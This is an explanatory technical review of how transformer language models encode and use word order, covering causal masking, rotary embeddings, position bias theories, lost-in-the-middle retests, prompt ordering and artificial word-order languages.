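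Two layers are enough for the mask to supply order. In the first layer, the last token of a prompt adds up the same terms whatever the order of the tokens before it. But what an earlier token attends to depends on the order: "bites" attends to "dog" in "dog bites man" but not in "bites dog man", where "dog" comes later. In the second layer, "man" therefore receives different content in the two versions.

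The mask may also let a model count the tokens before each position. Suppose a head spreads its attention equally over every token it can reach. A marker at the start of the text then gets a weight of 1/2 at the second position, 1/3 at the third and 1/500 at the five-hundredth, so its share of the head's output reveals the position. This gets less precise later in the text, since 1/500 and 1/501 are nearly equal. Haviv and colleagues found this pattern when they trained a small network to read each token's position from the model's internal vectors, and its predictions were less accurate later in the text. They propose counting as the explanation, but they did not isolate a mechanism. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) showed that positions can be read even from an untrained model given random input.

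The model without a position encoding also depends on the word order it infers. When Haviv and colleagues shuffled all the tokens before a chosen one, the model's average loss on that token rose from about 4 to about 11.

The mask cannot fully replace a positional encoding. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) trained small models on data that favoured particular positions. Models with only the mask could learn to favour the beginning of a sequence but not the end, whereas models with sinusoidal or rotary encodings learned both. Barbero and colleagues prove that a head without positional encoding cannot reliably attend to the previous token, because it cannot single out one token in a run of identical ones.

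*How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (Dawes, Alonso and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift in recent large models from RoPE to p-RoPE and then to no positional encoding in the layers that attend to the whole input. For example, Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, drops positional encoding entirely, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026). Its advertised context is one million tokens.

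Such models alternate these global layers with layers that mix information locally. In a sliding-window layer, for example, each token attends only to the last few dozen or few thousand tokens. Dawes and colleagues explain how this gives the global layers information about distance. Suppose a local layer averages the last 64 tokens. Two tokens ten places apart then share 54 of their 64 terms, and tokens more than 64 places apart share none, so nearby tokens end up with similar vectors. The next global layer can use that similarity as a measure of distance. If the local layer instead averaged all the tokens so far, two tokens ten places apart near position 1,000 would share 99% of their terms, and the signal would be too faint to use.

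The pattern also appeared in models of 120 and 350 million parameters, where it grew stronger during training, and with Kimi's type of local layer. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (2026) reports that, in models combining both kinds of attention, the parts without a position encoding mainly find the rough location of information in a long text. Noise did more damage in the rotary parts. Findings about rotary pairs in Gemma or Llama may therefore not apply to the newest designs.

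### Position and meaning as separate terms

In the rotary formula, the same cosine depends on both distance and content. *LLM Biases* (2026) notes that this makes the effect of position hard to isolate. The arrows' lengths and starting angles differ between tokens, so the same change in distance could raise one token's score and lower another's.

Han and Ji found that trained models behave more simply than the formula allows. They began by approximating every score in a head as a sum of three numbers, one for the distance, one for the query and one for the key. The result had a correlation of 0.865 with the true scores. Next they fixed one query and calculated the score that every key would get at every distance, including distances where it did not actually stand. This gives a table with a row for each distance and a column for each key. One number per row plus one per column reproduced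 it with a correlation of 0.947. In symbols,

$$w(i-j,q,k)\approx f(q,i-j)+g(q,k)$$

where $w$ is the score, $f$ is the part due to position and $g$ is the part due to meaning.

Han and Ji say they used Llama-3.2-7B for this analysis, but Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024) release announcement lists only models with 1, 3, 11 and 90 billion parameters, so it is unclear which model they used. For their question-answering test, they name Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which does exist.

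They trace the additive pattern to a few slow pairs in which the keys are long and nearly the same for every token. The idea behind their proof fits in one line. Write such a key $k$ as the average key $\bar{k}$ plus a deviation, and let $M$ be the rotation for the distance $i-j$. The pair's contribution is then

$$q^{\top}Mk=q^{\top}M\bar{k}+q^{\top}(k-\bar{k})+q^{\top}(M-I)(k-\bar{k})$$

where $I$ leaves a vector unchanged. The first term depends on the distance but not on the particular key, so it belongs to $f$. The second depends on the key but not on the distance, so it belongs to $g$. Only the last term mixes the two, and it multiplies a small deviation by the small effect of the rotation.

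Suppose the query has length 1, the average key has length 10 and the deviation has length 1. If a token moves ten places in a pair that turns by 0.001 radians per token, the first term changes by at most 0.1 and the last by at most 0.01. The second term can range from −1 to 1, so differences in meaning can easily outweigh the effect of the move.

The theorem describes a limit in which the mixed term becomes negligible relative to $f$ or $g$, whichever varies more. It assumes that the slow pairs dominate the score and that their keys vary little around the average. It also assumes that a pair turns very little over the whole training length if its query and key start out pointing in nearly opposite directions. The cosine is almost flat near that starting position, so $f$ varies little and even a small mixed term could matter by comparison. When Han and Ji calculated $f$ and $g$ from the formulas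 in the proof, the sum had a correlation of 0.959 with the true scores. Han and Ji regard the pattern as learned because random initial parameters would not produce it.

A correlation of 0.959 leaves about 8% of the variance unexplained, and the softmax can magnify small errors in a score. Han and Ji explain tolerance to movement mainly by the separation of position from meaning, but this separation does not guarantee tolerance. ALiBi's scores add separate terms for meaning and position by design, yet its steepest head still divides a token's relative weight by 12 when the token moves five places back. Small shifts do little harm only if $f$ changes slowly with distance, as it does when rotation is slow.

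The same explanation applies to inputs longer than any seen in training. Methods such as LM-Infinite help a model handle these inputs by capping the distances that RoPE receives. Han and Ji plotted one layer's attention outputs with this cap in place and found that they stayed within their normal range.

### Small shifts on real questions

Han and Ji used Qasper, a set of questions about research papers, to test three ways of changing position, always within five tokens. They moved tokens in the text, shuffled the keys inside every attention layer, or left everything in place and changed the position numbers that RoPE used for the keys. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 42.53% on the original text.

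| Share of tokens affected | Text moved | Keys shuffled | Position numbers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 42.53% | 42.56% | 42.64% |
| 1% | 42.37% | 42.33% | 42.74% |
| 5% | 42.34% | 41.98% | 42.42% |
| 10% | 41.44% | 41.15% | 42.44% |
| 50% | 37.39% | 35.11% | 37.19% |

With up to 5% of tokens affected, the changes in score are too small to interpret. Several disturbed versions scored above the original, which suggests that differences of about 0.2 points are noise. With half the tokens affected, changing only the position numbers lowered the score about as much as moving the text, so wrong distances alone can cause a drop that large.

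Perplexity also changed little. On research papers, it rose by only 0.02 from 3.688 when Han and Ji moved 1% of the tokens by up to 1,000 places. Those moves are long, but the other 99% of the tokens stayed where they were.

These results support only the claim that a small model can answer questions about ordinary prose when some of the tokens are a few places out of position. Such shifts do little harm in prose because a paper often states a fact more than once and the words of a displaced phrase usually stay close together. Han and Ji did not test tasks in which the answer depends on exact alignment, such as copying a code, finding the fifth item in a list or reading down a column. They acknowledge that real tasks often involve more complex positional relations than the ones they studied.

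### Heads that track exact distances

Small shifts probably do more harm in those tasks, because models contain attention heads that depend on exact distances. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, searched Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for heads that give, on average, at least a tenth of their attention to the token a fixed distance back. All three models had such heads for distances of less than five tokens. When the researchers replaced the prompts with random tokens, most of these heads kept more than half of that attention, so the pattern hardly depends on the content of the text.

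In these heads, the queries or keys are almost identical for every token before rotation. The lengths and starting angles in the rotary formula are then nearly constant, so the score depends almost entirely on distance. The fast and medium pairs line up at one distance and produce a peak there. Han and Ji's sum also fits this pattern, with $g$ nearly constant and $f$ steep, so a head can correlate highly with the sum and still be disrupted by a one-place shift.

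A single fast pair could do this in principle. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) gives a construction in which the score is $\beta\cos(i-j-n)$, where $n$ is the wanted distance and $\beta$ sets the strength. The token exactly $n$ places back scores highest, but some others score almost as high. A token 44 places further back has a cosine of 0.9998, because 44 radians is almost exactly seven full turns. The head needs a very large $\beta$ to separate them. *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (2026) shows that rounding limits the length over which the right token is sure to score highest.

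In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) tested what the pairs do by zeroing some of them in a model with 127 million parameters. One head gave 99% of its attention to the previous token. Zeroing the eight fastest pairs in its keys reduced that to 8%, while zeroing the twelve slowest reduced it only to 75%.

This previous-token head is part of an induction circuit, which continues repeated patterns. Given "a b c a b", the circuit predicts "c". The previous-token head records at "c" that "b" came before it. A later head, called an induction head, attends to the token recorded as following "b" and copies it. The induction heads relied mostly on slow pairs, as expected, since the earlier "b" could be any distance away. But they depend on the precise record from the previous-token heads. When the researchers removed both previous-token heads, one induction head's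 attention to the correct token fell from 70% to 1%.

Swapping two neighbouring tokens should therefore be enough to make the circuit predict the wrong token. If the first "b" and "c" change places, the text reads "a c b a b", and the token recorded as following "b" is now "a". Such a swap would rarely matter in a Qasper paper, but in a list of serial numbers it could lead to a wrong answer.

Reversing a text puts each token's right-hand neighbour on its left, which flips the sign of every relative position. *Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning* (2026) fed reversed text to a RoPE model trained to grade reasoning, and the model did no better than chance. The paper attributes the failure to RoPE, but a grader with a different position encoding might also fail, because it too would not have been trained on reversed text.

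Layout can also depend on exact distances. In the nine-word grid from the beginning, each word is exactly four tokens after the word above it, counting the line break. A head that attends four tokens back could follow a column, but it would miss the word above if a long word split into two tokens and made the distance five. Most real tables have longer rows, so the distances are larger. Cheng and colleagues found heads that favour distances of more than 1,000 tokens, but only about a thousandth of those heads' attention went to the favoured position.

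## Why the place of a passage in the input changes its influence

Distance affects how much weight a token gets in a single attention step. But a model has dozens of layers, so a token can also influence the answer indirectly, through other tokens that attended to it in earlier layers. These indirect routes give some positions in the input more influence than others regardless of the text there, an effect researchers call position bias.

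### A worked example with four tokens

If each token in a four-token text divides its attention equally among itself and the tokens before it, then after one layer the last token's vector is an equal mixture of all four tokens. This example ignores residual connections, positional encoding and content for now.

In the second layer, the last token averages the four positions again, but these now hold mixtures. Position 1 still contains only token 1, which can attend to nothing else. Token 1 also makes up half of position 2, a third of position 3 and a quarter of position 4. Its share of the final mixture is therefore

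$$\frac14\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\frac14\right)\approx 0.52$$

Token 4 appears only in the mixture at position 4, so its share is $\frac14\times\frac14\approx 0.06$. Tokens 2 and 3 have shares of 0.27 and 0.15. Token 1 has the largest share because it has four routes to the last position, one through each position, while token 4 has only one.

Residual connections increase the last token's influence. Suppose they carry half of the signal in each layer and attention supplies the other half. The last token's own content can then pass through both layers without averaging, and the four tokens' shares of influence become 0.26, 0.19, 0.16 and 0.39. The first and last tokens now have more influence than the middle two, so the curve has a U shape.

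The same arithmetic works for deeper networks:

| Layers | Signal from attention in each layer | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | all | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 2 | half | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 10 | half | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 10 | one tenth | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.46 |

When attention and residual connections contribute equally to each layer, the U-shaped pattern disappears after ten layers, and the first token has 87% of the influence. The pattern returns if attention supplies only a tenth of the signal in each layer. Any theory of position bias therefore has to include a value for the strength of the residual connections, and the main theories differ on that value.

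### Three theories of the curve

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* leaves residual connections out and proves that, as the number of layers grows, the share of every token except the first shrinks to zero. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so in every layer each token gives the first token at least some minimum weight $\varepsilon$. The first token attends only to itself and never gives any of this back. After $t$ layers, the share of the token at position $j$ is at most

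$$C\,\big(1-(j-1)\,\varepsilon\big)^{t}$$

where $C$ is a constant below 1. The proof assumes that the matrices producing queries and keys stay within a fixed size, which keeps $\varepsilon$ above zero. A sliding window slows the collapse onto the first token but does not prevent it.

Positional encodings work against the collapse. Suppose every head subtracts an ALiBi penalty of $m$ per token of distance. A route from a token $x$ places back then has a weight proportional to $e^{-mx}$, however many steps it takes, because the penalties along the way add up to $mx$. But the number of routes increases with distance. Influence is greatest where these two effects balance, at roughly

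$$x^{*}=\frac{t}{e^{m}-1}$$

tokens back, where $t$ is now one less than the number of layers. With 32 layers, this is about 48 tokens for $m = 1/2$ and about 7,900 for $m = 1/256$. Adding layers shifts influence towards the beginning of the text, and a steeper penalty shifts it towards the end. The paper derives a similar but weaker effect for rotary position embedding, assuming that the model uses only slow pairs.

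Trained models do not collapse onto the first token. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, explain this by including residual connections at their measured strength. They describe each layer by a matrix

$$R^{(t)}=(1-\lambda_t)\,I+\lambda_t A^{(t)}$$

where $A^{(t)}$ is the layer's average attention pattern, $I$ leaves every token as it was, and $\lambda_t$ is the fraction of the signal that comes from attention. Multiplying the matrices of all the layers gives the total influence of each token on the last one. The table above uses the same formula with $\lambda$ fixed at 1, 0.5 or 0.1. Herasimchyk and colleagues instead measured $\lambda$ in every layer of ten trained models, by comparing the size of the attention output with the size of the vectors it joins.

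They then compared the predicted curve with measured influence, which is how much a small change to each token's vector would change the probability of the model's predicted next token. They measured the error as the average distance that influence would have to move for the two curves to match, as a fraction of the text's length. Over 30 combinations of model and text collection, the error averaged 0.62 without residual connections, 0.60 with an even split and 0.09 with the measured strengths. In a text of 256 tokens, that is about 158 positions without residual connections and about 23 with the measured strengths.

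This result does not depend much on how one measures influence. When Herasimchyk and colleagues blanked out one token at a time instead, the average discrepancy was 0.10, and the two measures differed by 0.06. They also predicted how influence would change if every attention output in a model became 20% stronger or weaker. All 24 measured changes at the beginnings and ends of texts went in the predicted direction, although four were too small to distinguish from zero and most were smaller than predicted. This is better evidence than a close fit alone, because the predictions did not use any measurements of influence from the altered models.

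The theory is more convincing for ALiBi models than for rotary ones. For ALiBi models, the researchers could remove the text's content from the attention scores and predict the curve from the mask, the penalties and the residual strengths. Removing content from a rotary model also removes its positional signal, so for those models they used the actual attention, averaged over many texts. The good fit for rotary models therefore does not show that architecture alone produces their curves. The curve is also not always U-shaped. In the paper's three-token example, the last token attends almost entirely to the second, which ends up with 84% of the influence.

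*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) argues that the U exists before training. In a network with random parameters, queries and keys are unrelated, so their scores average zero and each token spreads its attention roughly equally, as in the four-token example. Rotary embedding doesn't change this, because a random query or key is just as random after it is rotated. Chowdhury measured influence in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model reading 2,048 tokens. The U appeared with and without rotary embedding, and the two curves had a rank correlation of 0.99.

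Influence still followed a U-shaped curve after training. On texts from a question-answering dataset, the highest influence was about 100 times the lowest in the untrained model and about 1,000 times the lowest in the trained one. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents with no separators, training also added spikes in influence at the joins, which shows that the trained model responds to content as well as position.

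Chowdhury calls the argument of Herasimchyk and colleagues partly circular because it takes the residual strengths from trained models. Herasimchyk and colleagues object that Chowdhury uses the same residual strength for every layer, which makes influence collapse onto the first token as a network gets deeper. They add that Chowdhury's formula for long texts gives a falling curve with a spike at the final token, unlike the broad U in trained models. The criticisms on both sides are fair, but the theories answer different questions, since Chowdhury's explains where the bias starts and the other describes it in trained models.

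Chowdhury also makes two claims that the evidence does not support. The first is that changing rotary embedding only treats a symptom. Rotation has no effect on average when queries and keys are random, but training makes them non-random. The second is that middle tokens fall into a "factorial dead zone", where their influence is on the order of $1/(H-1)!$ for $H$ layers. For 24 layers, that is about $4\times10^{-23}$, but the highest measured influence was only about 100 times the lowest. The factorial comes from the formula without residual connections, and middle tokens have far more influence when those connections are included.

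### Attention sinks

Many trained models give the first token a large share of their attention even when its content is irrelevant. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. A common explanation is that a head's attention weights must sum to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. The apostrophe head in Gemma, which attends to the marker at the start of the text when there is no apostrophe, fits this explanation.

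*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* links sinks to the collapse onto the first token. In earlier experiments it cites, sliding-window models developed a sink at the first token of the text, not at the start of each window. When a group of opening tokens was visible to every token, all the tokens in that group became sinks. Replacing softmax with a function that can give a weight of zero weakened the effect. These results match the proof, in which influence collects on tokens that every other token can reach.

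In an untrained network, each token divides its attention almost equally, so no token stands out in any one layer. Early tokens gain influence only as the layers accumulate. A head must learn to give most of its weight to the first token. Chowdhury therefore confuses attention in one layer with influence over many when claiming that attention sinks exist before training.

### Does the bias survive scrambled words?

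Herasimchyk and colleagues write that position bias persists when words are scrambled, citing *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026). Rahimi and colleagues tested four models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3-8B, by moving a ten-word window through each text one word at a time, so that every word appeared at every position. For each layer, they calculated how much each position contributed to predicting the next token and averaged the results over all the words to get a profile of the text. The profiles for eight ordinary texts and one scrambled text had correlations above 0.99.

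This supports only the claim that in short windows the average importance of a position hardly depends on the text's meaning. It does not show that the models understood the scrambled text. The high correlation is also weaker evidence than it seems, because each profile has only ten points and a tall peak at the end. Two profiles that share the peak would correlate strongly even if they differed elsewhere. In windows of 50 words, Rahimi and colleagues found a clearer dip in the middle, as in longer texts.

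Rahimi and colleagues also found that recent words became more important in later layers, while the importance of the first words peaked early and then declined. This need not contradict the proof that depth favours the first token, because they measure where the useful information is at a given layer, while the proof tracks which tokens it originally came from. By the final layer, that information must all be at the last position, because the model predicts the next token from the vector at that position alone.

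### From influence to accuracy

A token can strongly influence the output without the model using it correctly. Neither Herasimchyk and colleagues nor Chowdhury claims to predict how often a model finds the right answer.

The best-known test of accuracy comes from *Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 paper by Nelson Liu and colleagues. They gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. According to Chowdhury, GPT-3.5 and Claude answered well when it was near the beginning or end of the set, and much worse when it was in the middle.

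Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Make Position Uninformative*, repeated the test with newer open models and with Vicuna-7B, a model from 2023. They also fine-tuned the models on sets of 20 documents in random order, one of which contained the answer. They trained each model to give the same answer it gave when it was shown only that document. The fine-tuning of Vicuna-7B used only 2,287 examples.

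| Position of the answer among 20 documents | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B before fine-tuning | 62.8% | 53.3% | 52.2% | 51.3% | 63.5% |
| Vicuna-7B after fine-tuning | 58.4% | 61.5% | 64.6% | 68.1% | 73.9% |

The dip in the middle disappeared. The causal mask still gave early tokens extra attention, but the model had learned to rely more on what the documents said. Ma and colleagues also tried directly training the model to attend to the right document. This increased attention to that document three times as much as their own method did, but accuracy was no higher than with their method. Attention maps are therefore a poor guide to whether a model will answer correctly.

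The curve also depends on the training data. Training on correct answers with the documents in a search engine's order, which puts the most misleading ones first, gave 53.3% accuracy at the first position. Shuffling the same documents raised this to 62.2%. A model trained on search results learns that a promising document at the top is often wrong, and then relies too little on documents in that position. Similarly, the small networks in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* developed a U-shaped accuracy curve only when their training data favoured both the first and last items.

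After fine-tuning, Vicuna-7B was still more accurate when the relevant passage was towards the end of the input. Ma and colleagues traced this bias to rotary embedding. Reducing the rotation between positions in the documents made accuracy more even, which is further evidence against Chowdhury's view that such changes reduce the effect without addressing its cause.

### Retests on newer models

Several papers from 2026 still find that models are weaker on passages in the middle of the input. In *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026), Qwen3 models of three sizes showed the U-shaped performance curve on the *Lost in the Middle* task. Strengthening attention to the middle passages reversed the curve, while strengthening attention to all the passages could make the dip in the middle slightly worse.

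*Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) tested Hunyuan-A13B on texts of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens with one planted fact. The model was most uncertain about the answer when the fact was between 30% and 80% of the way through the text. Further training on long texts greatly reduced this weakness, which again suggests that the architecture does not make it unavoidable.

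According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, large models reading natural text usually recall the end of the input better than the beginning, though the paper also reports a case of the opposite. It cites other work in which the U-shaped pattern, with weaker recall in the middle, persisted when a model had to combine several facts and was more severe in languages other than English.

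Not every task shows the U-shaped pattern. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) placed rules at five positions in the files that tell coding agents how to behave and found no detectable effect of position, though its data could not rule out a small U-shaped effect. The paper tentatively suggests that the effect is strongest when a model has to find one particular fact, whereas a rule in such a file applies all the time.

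Mai and Attia (2025), in *HELM Long Context*, set up a public comparison of leading models on inputs of hundreds of thousands of tokens. They noted that earlier models had failed even to find a single planted sentence, and that recent models could still improve on many of the harder tests. However, an overall score on such a test does not show whether the errors come from the middle of the input. The retests that vary position mostly use small and medium-sized open models, so they do not establish how large the effect of position is in the strongest commercial models of late 2026.

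### Reading a passage before the question

The causal mask also prevents a passage's vectors from including information from a question that comes after it. Putting the question first lets the passage's vectors include that information, but the question's vectors then contain nothing from the passage.

*Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) reports tests of 21 models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions about short passages. Average accuracy was 69.3% when the passage came first, followed by the question and the answer options. When the passage came after the question and options, accuracy was 54.5%, nearly the same as with no passage.

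The experiments ruled out two simpler explanations. If the second order were just unfamiliar, worked examples should have helped a lot, but five of them raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. The models also retained the options, since they could repeat them at least as accurately in the second order as in the better one.

Ok and Lee attribute the gap to the mask. When the options come first, their vectors contain nothing about the passage, so the last token has to compare every option with the passage by itself. Three experiments tested this explanation:

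- With the passage first, preventing the options from attending to it lowered accuracy from 69.3% to 42.5%.
- With the passage last, replacing the options' vectors with those from the better order raised accuracy by 6.0 points.
- Repeating the options after the passage raised accuracy by 8.2 points.

The drop to 42.5% is larger than the explanation predicts, since the models scored 54.5% with the worse order, where the options also have no access to the passage. Some of the drop probably comes from interfering with the model in a way that did not occur in training. The other two results are more convincing, but each recovers at most about half of the gap.

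The gap was 6 to 7 points on the two tests with the shortest passages and 21 to 25 points on the two with longer ones. Ok and Lee conclude that longer passages make the problem worse. But the tests also differ in other ways. One with short passages covers science, and models may be able to answer many of its questions without the passage.

Written reasoning gives a model more steps after it has read the whole input. It roughly halved the gap, from 14.7 to 7.5 points, and reduced it by 83% for a larger Gemini model. Models that reason before answering should therefore be less sensitive to this ordering, though it may still affect them.

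### Does an early question change how the model reads?

A model that receives the question before a passage could in principle use the question while processing the passage, as a person can. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) found signs of this in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles both images and text. When the question came after the image, preventing the answer position from attending to the question lowered accuracy by 5.6 points. When the question came first, this had no effect, but preventing the answer position from attending to the image lowered accuracy by 9.6 points. The image's vectors apparently already contained information from the question.

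*Character Information in Language Models* (2026) found no such effect in a test on single words. Asking for a word's last letter before showing the word seemed to make that letter easier to read from the word's vectors in all 16 models. But the prompts also began differently, and in a control with no question before the word, changing "The word" to "In the word" altered the vectors just as much. An early question changes the vectors that follow it, but so does any other early text, and the change isn't necessarily useful.

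Asking the question both before and after a set of documents does not reliably help either. Ma and colleagues found that a prompt of this kind widened the performance gap between documents at the ends of the input and those in the middle.

### Repeating the prompt

Repeating the whole prompt avoids having to choose an order, and Leviathan and colleagues found that it sometimes improved accuracy greatly. When they asked for the 25th name in a list of 50, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite answered correctly 21% of the time with one copy of the prompt and 97% with two. The request came after the list, so the model first processed the names before reaching the instruction that required counting them.

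In earlier work that Leviathan and colleagues cite, repeating only the question brought no gains. The mask can explain this too, since a second copy of the question at the end does not change the passage's vectors. Repetition also hardly helps models that reason before answering, and Leviathan and colleagues suggest this is because such models often begin by restating the request, which has a similar effect.

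Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *PARTREP* that a second copy of a long input doubles the memory needed for keys and values and quadruples the computation for attention while the model reads the prompt. They repeated only the tokens that were hardest for the model to predict, on the theory that the surrounding text contains the least information about them. Across eight benchmarks, this kept most of the benefit of full repetition with 59% of its memory and 79% of its computation during reading.

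## What next-token training teaches a model about order

A language model computes the probability of a text from left to right, but the probability itself does not depend on that direction. Take a toy language with only four sentences:

| Sentence | Probability |
|---|---|
| dog bites man | 0.4 |
| dog sees cat | 0.3 |
| dog bites cat | 0.2 |
| cat sees man | 0.1 |

The probability of "dog bites man" comes out the same whichever word the calculation starts from:

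- Forwards, "dog" has a 0.9 chance of coming first, "bites" then has a 2/3 chance of coming second, and "man" a 2/3 chance of coming third. The product is 0.9 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.4.
- Backwards, "man" has a 0.5 chance of coming third, "bites" then has a 0.8 chance of coming second, and "dog" is certain. The product is 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.4.
- Starting in the middle, "bites" has a 0.6 chance of coming second, "man" then has a 2/3 chance of coming third, and "dog" is again certain. The product is 0.6 × 2/3 × 1 = 0.4.

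The products agree because each factor is a ratio of two probabilities, and the intermediate terms cancel. In the forward direction,

$$P(w_1)\times\frac{P(w_1,w_2)}{P(w_1)}\times\frac{P(w_1,w_2,w_3)}{P(w_1,w_2)}=P(w_1,w_2,w_3)$$

This is the chain rule of probability. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves the result for texts of any length and any fixed order of prediction. Perplexity depends only on the length of the text and its total probability, so an ideal model would have the same perplexity for every order of prediction. Each word keeps its place in the sentence, and only the order of prediction changes. Rearranging the words to get "Man bites dog" makes a different sentence, which has a probability of zero in the toy language.

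### GPT-2 trained in three orders

Real models only estimate these probabilities, and some factors may be easier to learn than others. Luo and colleagues tested this by training 27 GPT-2 models from scratch on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers. They used three model sizes (124, 355 and 774 million parameters) and three token orders (forwards, backwards and scrambled), with three random starting points for each combination. The scrambled order was fixed, so models could in principle learn where each token belonged.

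On 9,413 unseen passages, the forward and backward models' perplexities had a correlation above 0.99, but the forward models had slightly lower perplexity on average. Measured relative to its variation between passages, this gap grew from 0.19 for the smallest models to 0.67 for the largest, so larger models did not come closer to the theoretical equality. The scrambled-order models did far worse, with a gap above 2 on the same scale at every size.

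The backward models were as good as the forward ones at telling real neuroscience abstracts from versions with altered results. The scrambled-order models could not be tested this way because many of the abstracts were too short for their fixed scramble. In *Backwards Compatible*, a blog post about the work, Luo and Love (2025) suggest that language models are general pattern learners and do not just mimic how people learn language.

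Luo and colleagues attribute the differences in perplexity to attention. The forward and backward models favoured the nearest and the most distant tokens, while the scrambled-order models spread their attention more evenly in the early and middle layers. This does not establish that attention caused the differences, because the unusual attention patterns may be a result of the scrambled data. A random scramble moves former neighbours about a third of the window apart on average, so a model that kept attending to nearby tokens would get little useful information from them. Luo and colleagues agree that the data helps to shape the attention patterns.

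A missing start marker can also distort comparisons between directions. Without one, the model never predicts the first token it reads, so a forward model skips the first word and a backward model skips the last. In the toy language, the products would then be 0.44 and 0.8, even with perfect models. Luo and colleagues found this flaw in several earlier studies, including a well-known experiment on reordered languages.

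### Languages with artificial word orders

That experiment grew out of a dispute in linguistics. Noam Chomsky and others had claimed that language models learn "impossible" languages, which people could not acquire, as easily as real ones. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested this by training small GPT-2 models on altered versions of an English corpus. Three of the alterations work like this:

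```
English          the old dog slept by the warm fire
reversed         fire warm the by slept dog old the
every other      the dog by warm old slept the fire
fixed shuffle    by fire the the old warm slept dog
```

The fixed shuffle applied one arbitrary order to all sentences of the same length. Kallini and colleagues also tried a random shuffle, with a new order for every sentence, and shuffles within small windows. All of these moved tokens rather than whole words, so they could break up words.

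Kallini and colleagues measured GPT-2's perplexity on 10,000 test sentences throughout training. The random shuffle was hardest, followed by the fixed shuffles and then the window shuffles, which got easier as the windows got smaller. Reversed English was much closer to normal English. They conclude that GPT-2 learns possible languages more easily than impossible ones, and suggest this is because words that help predict each other usually stand close together. Reversal keeps those words close, while a full shuffle separates them.

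The random shuffle is a poor test of learning because even a perfect model cannot predict a random order. Eight different words, for example, can be arranged in 40,320 ways. Reversal and the fixed shuffle are fairer tests because anyone who knows the rule can recover the original sentence.

Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, used much the same method and reached the opposite conclusion. They trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia text in nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian, and altered each language in six ways:

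- shuffling whole sentences in a fixed way
- swapping neighbouring words in pairs
- reversing whole sentences
- reversing sentences from a random point onward
- swapping only the first and third words
- moving a marker from just after each verb to three words later

The real language had lower average perplexity over training than its altered version in 28 of the 54 pairs, about what chance would produce. Perplexity also varied far more between languages than between a language and its altered versions.

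Part of the disagreement comes from how Ziv and colleagues count. Their total counts a swap of two words the same as a shuffle of the whole sentence. It also ignores the size of each difference, although many of the learning curves nearly coincided. The real language was easier to learn in only 2 of 9 cases each for full reversal and the swap of two words. Both of these keep most neighbouring words together, so Kallini and colleagues' explanation would predict only small differences there. For the neighbour swaps, the real language was easier in 8 of 9 cases.

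Ziv and colleagues also trained their models differently from Kallini and colleagues. They split their text at spaces, so they moved whole words, and they did not raise the learning rate gradually at the start. They acknowledge that such choices could have reversed the results, but argue that a theory about human language should not depend on them. That is a reasonable objection to using these curves as evidence about human language.

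Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models*, replaced the separate kinds of shuffle with a single adjustable scale. They drew word orders with probability

$$P(\pi)\propto e^{-\theta\,d(\pi)}$$

where $\pi$ is an order, $d(\pi)$ is the number of swaps between neighbours needed to restore the original, and $\theta$ sets how regular the language is. For a three-word sentence with $\theta=1$, the original order has a probability of 49% and the full reversal 2%. At $\theta=0$, all six orders are equally likely. At $\theta=-1$, the reversal has 49% and the original 2%. The researchers drew one order for each sentence length and applied it to every sentence of that length.

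They trained small models on European Parliament speeches in ten languages, with 28 values of $\theta$ for each. Surprisal, the logarithm of perplexity, was highest around $\theta=0$ and fell towards both ends of the scale. The typical difference between a variant and its mirror image was only about 6% of the increase caused by fully irregular order.

These results support Kallini and colleagues' findings on shuffling and help explain why Ziv and colleagues found so little effect from reversal. A language that people could not learn is not necessarily hard for a language model, so a study's conclusion depends on which alterations it includes.

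Shuffling tokens raised surprisal more than shuffling words did, especially in languages like Finnish that tend to have many tokens per word. A token shuffle therefore partly tests how well a model handles broken words. As a group, languages with freer word order, such as Czech, showed no less of a rise in surprisal from shuffling than languages like English. Statistics about each language's vocabulary predicted the differences between languages much better than freedom of word order did, although ten languages is a small sample.

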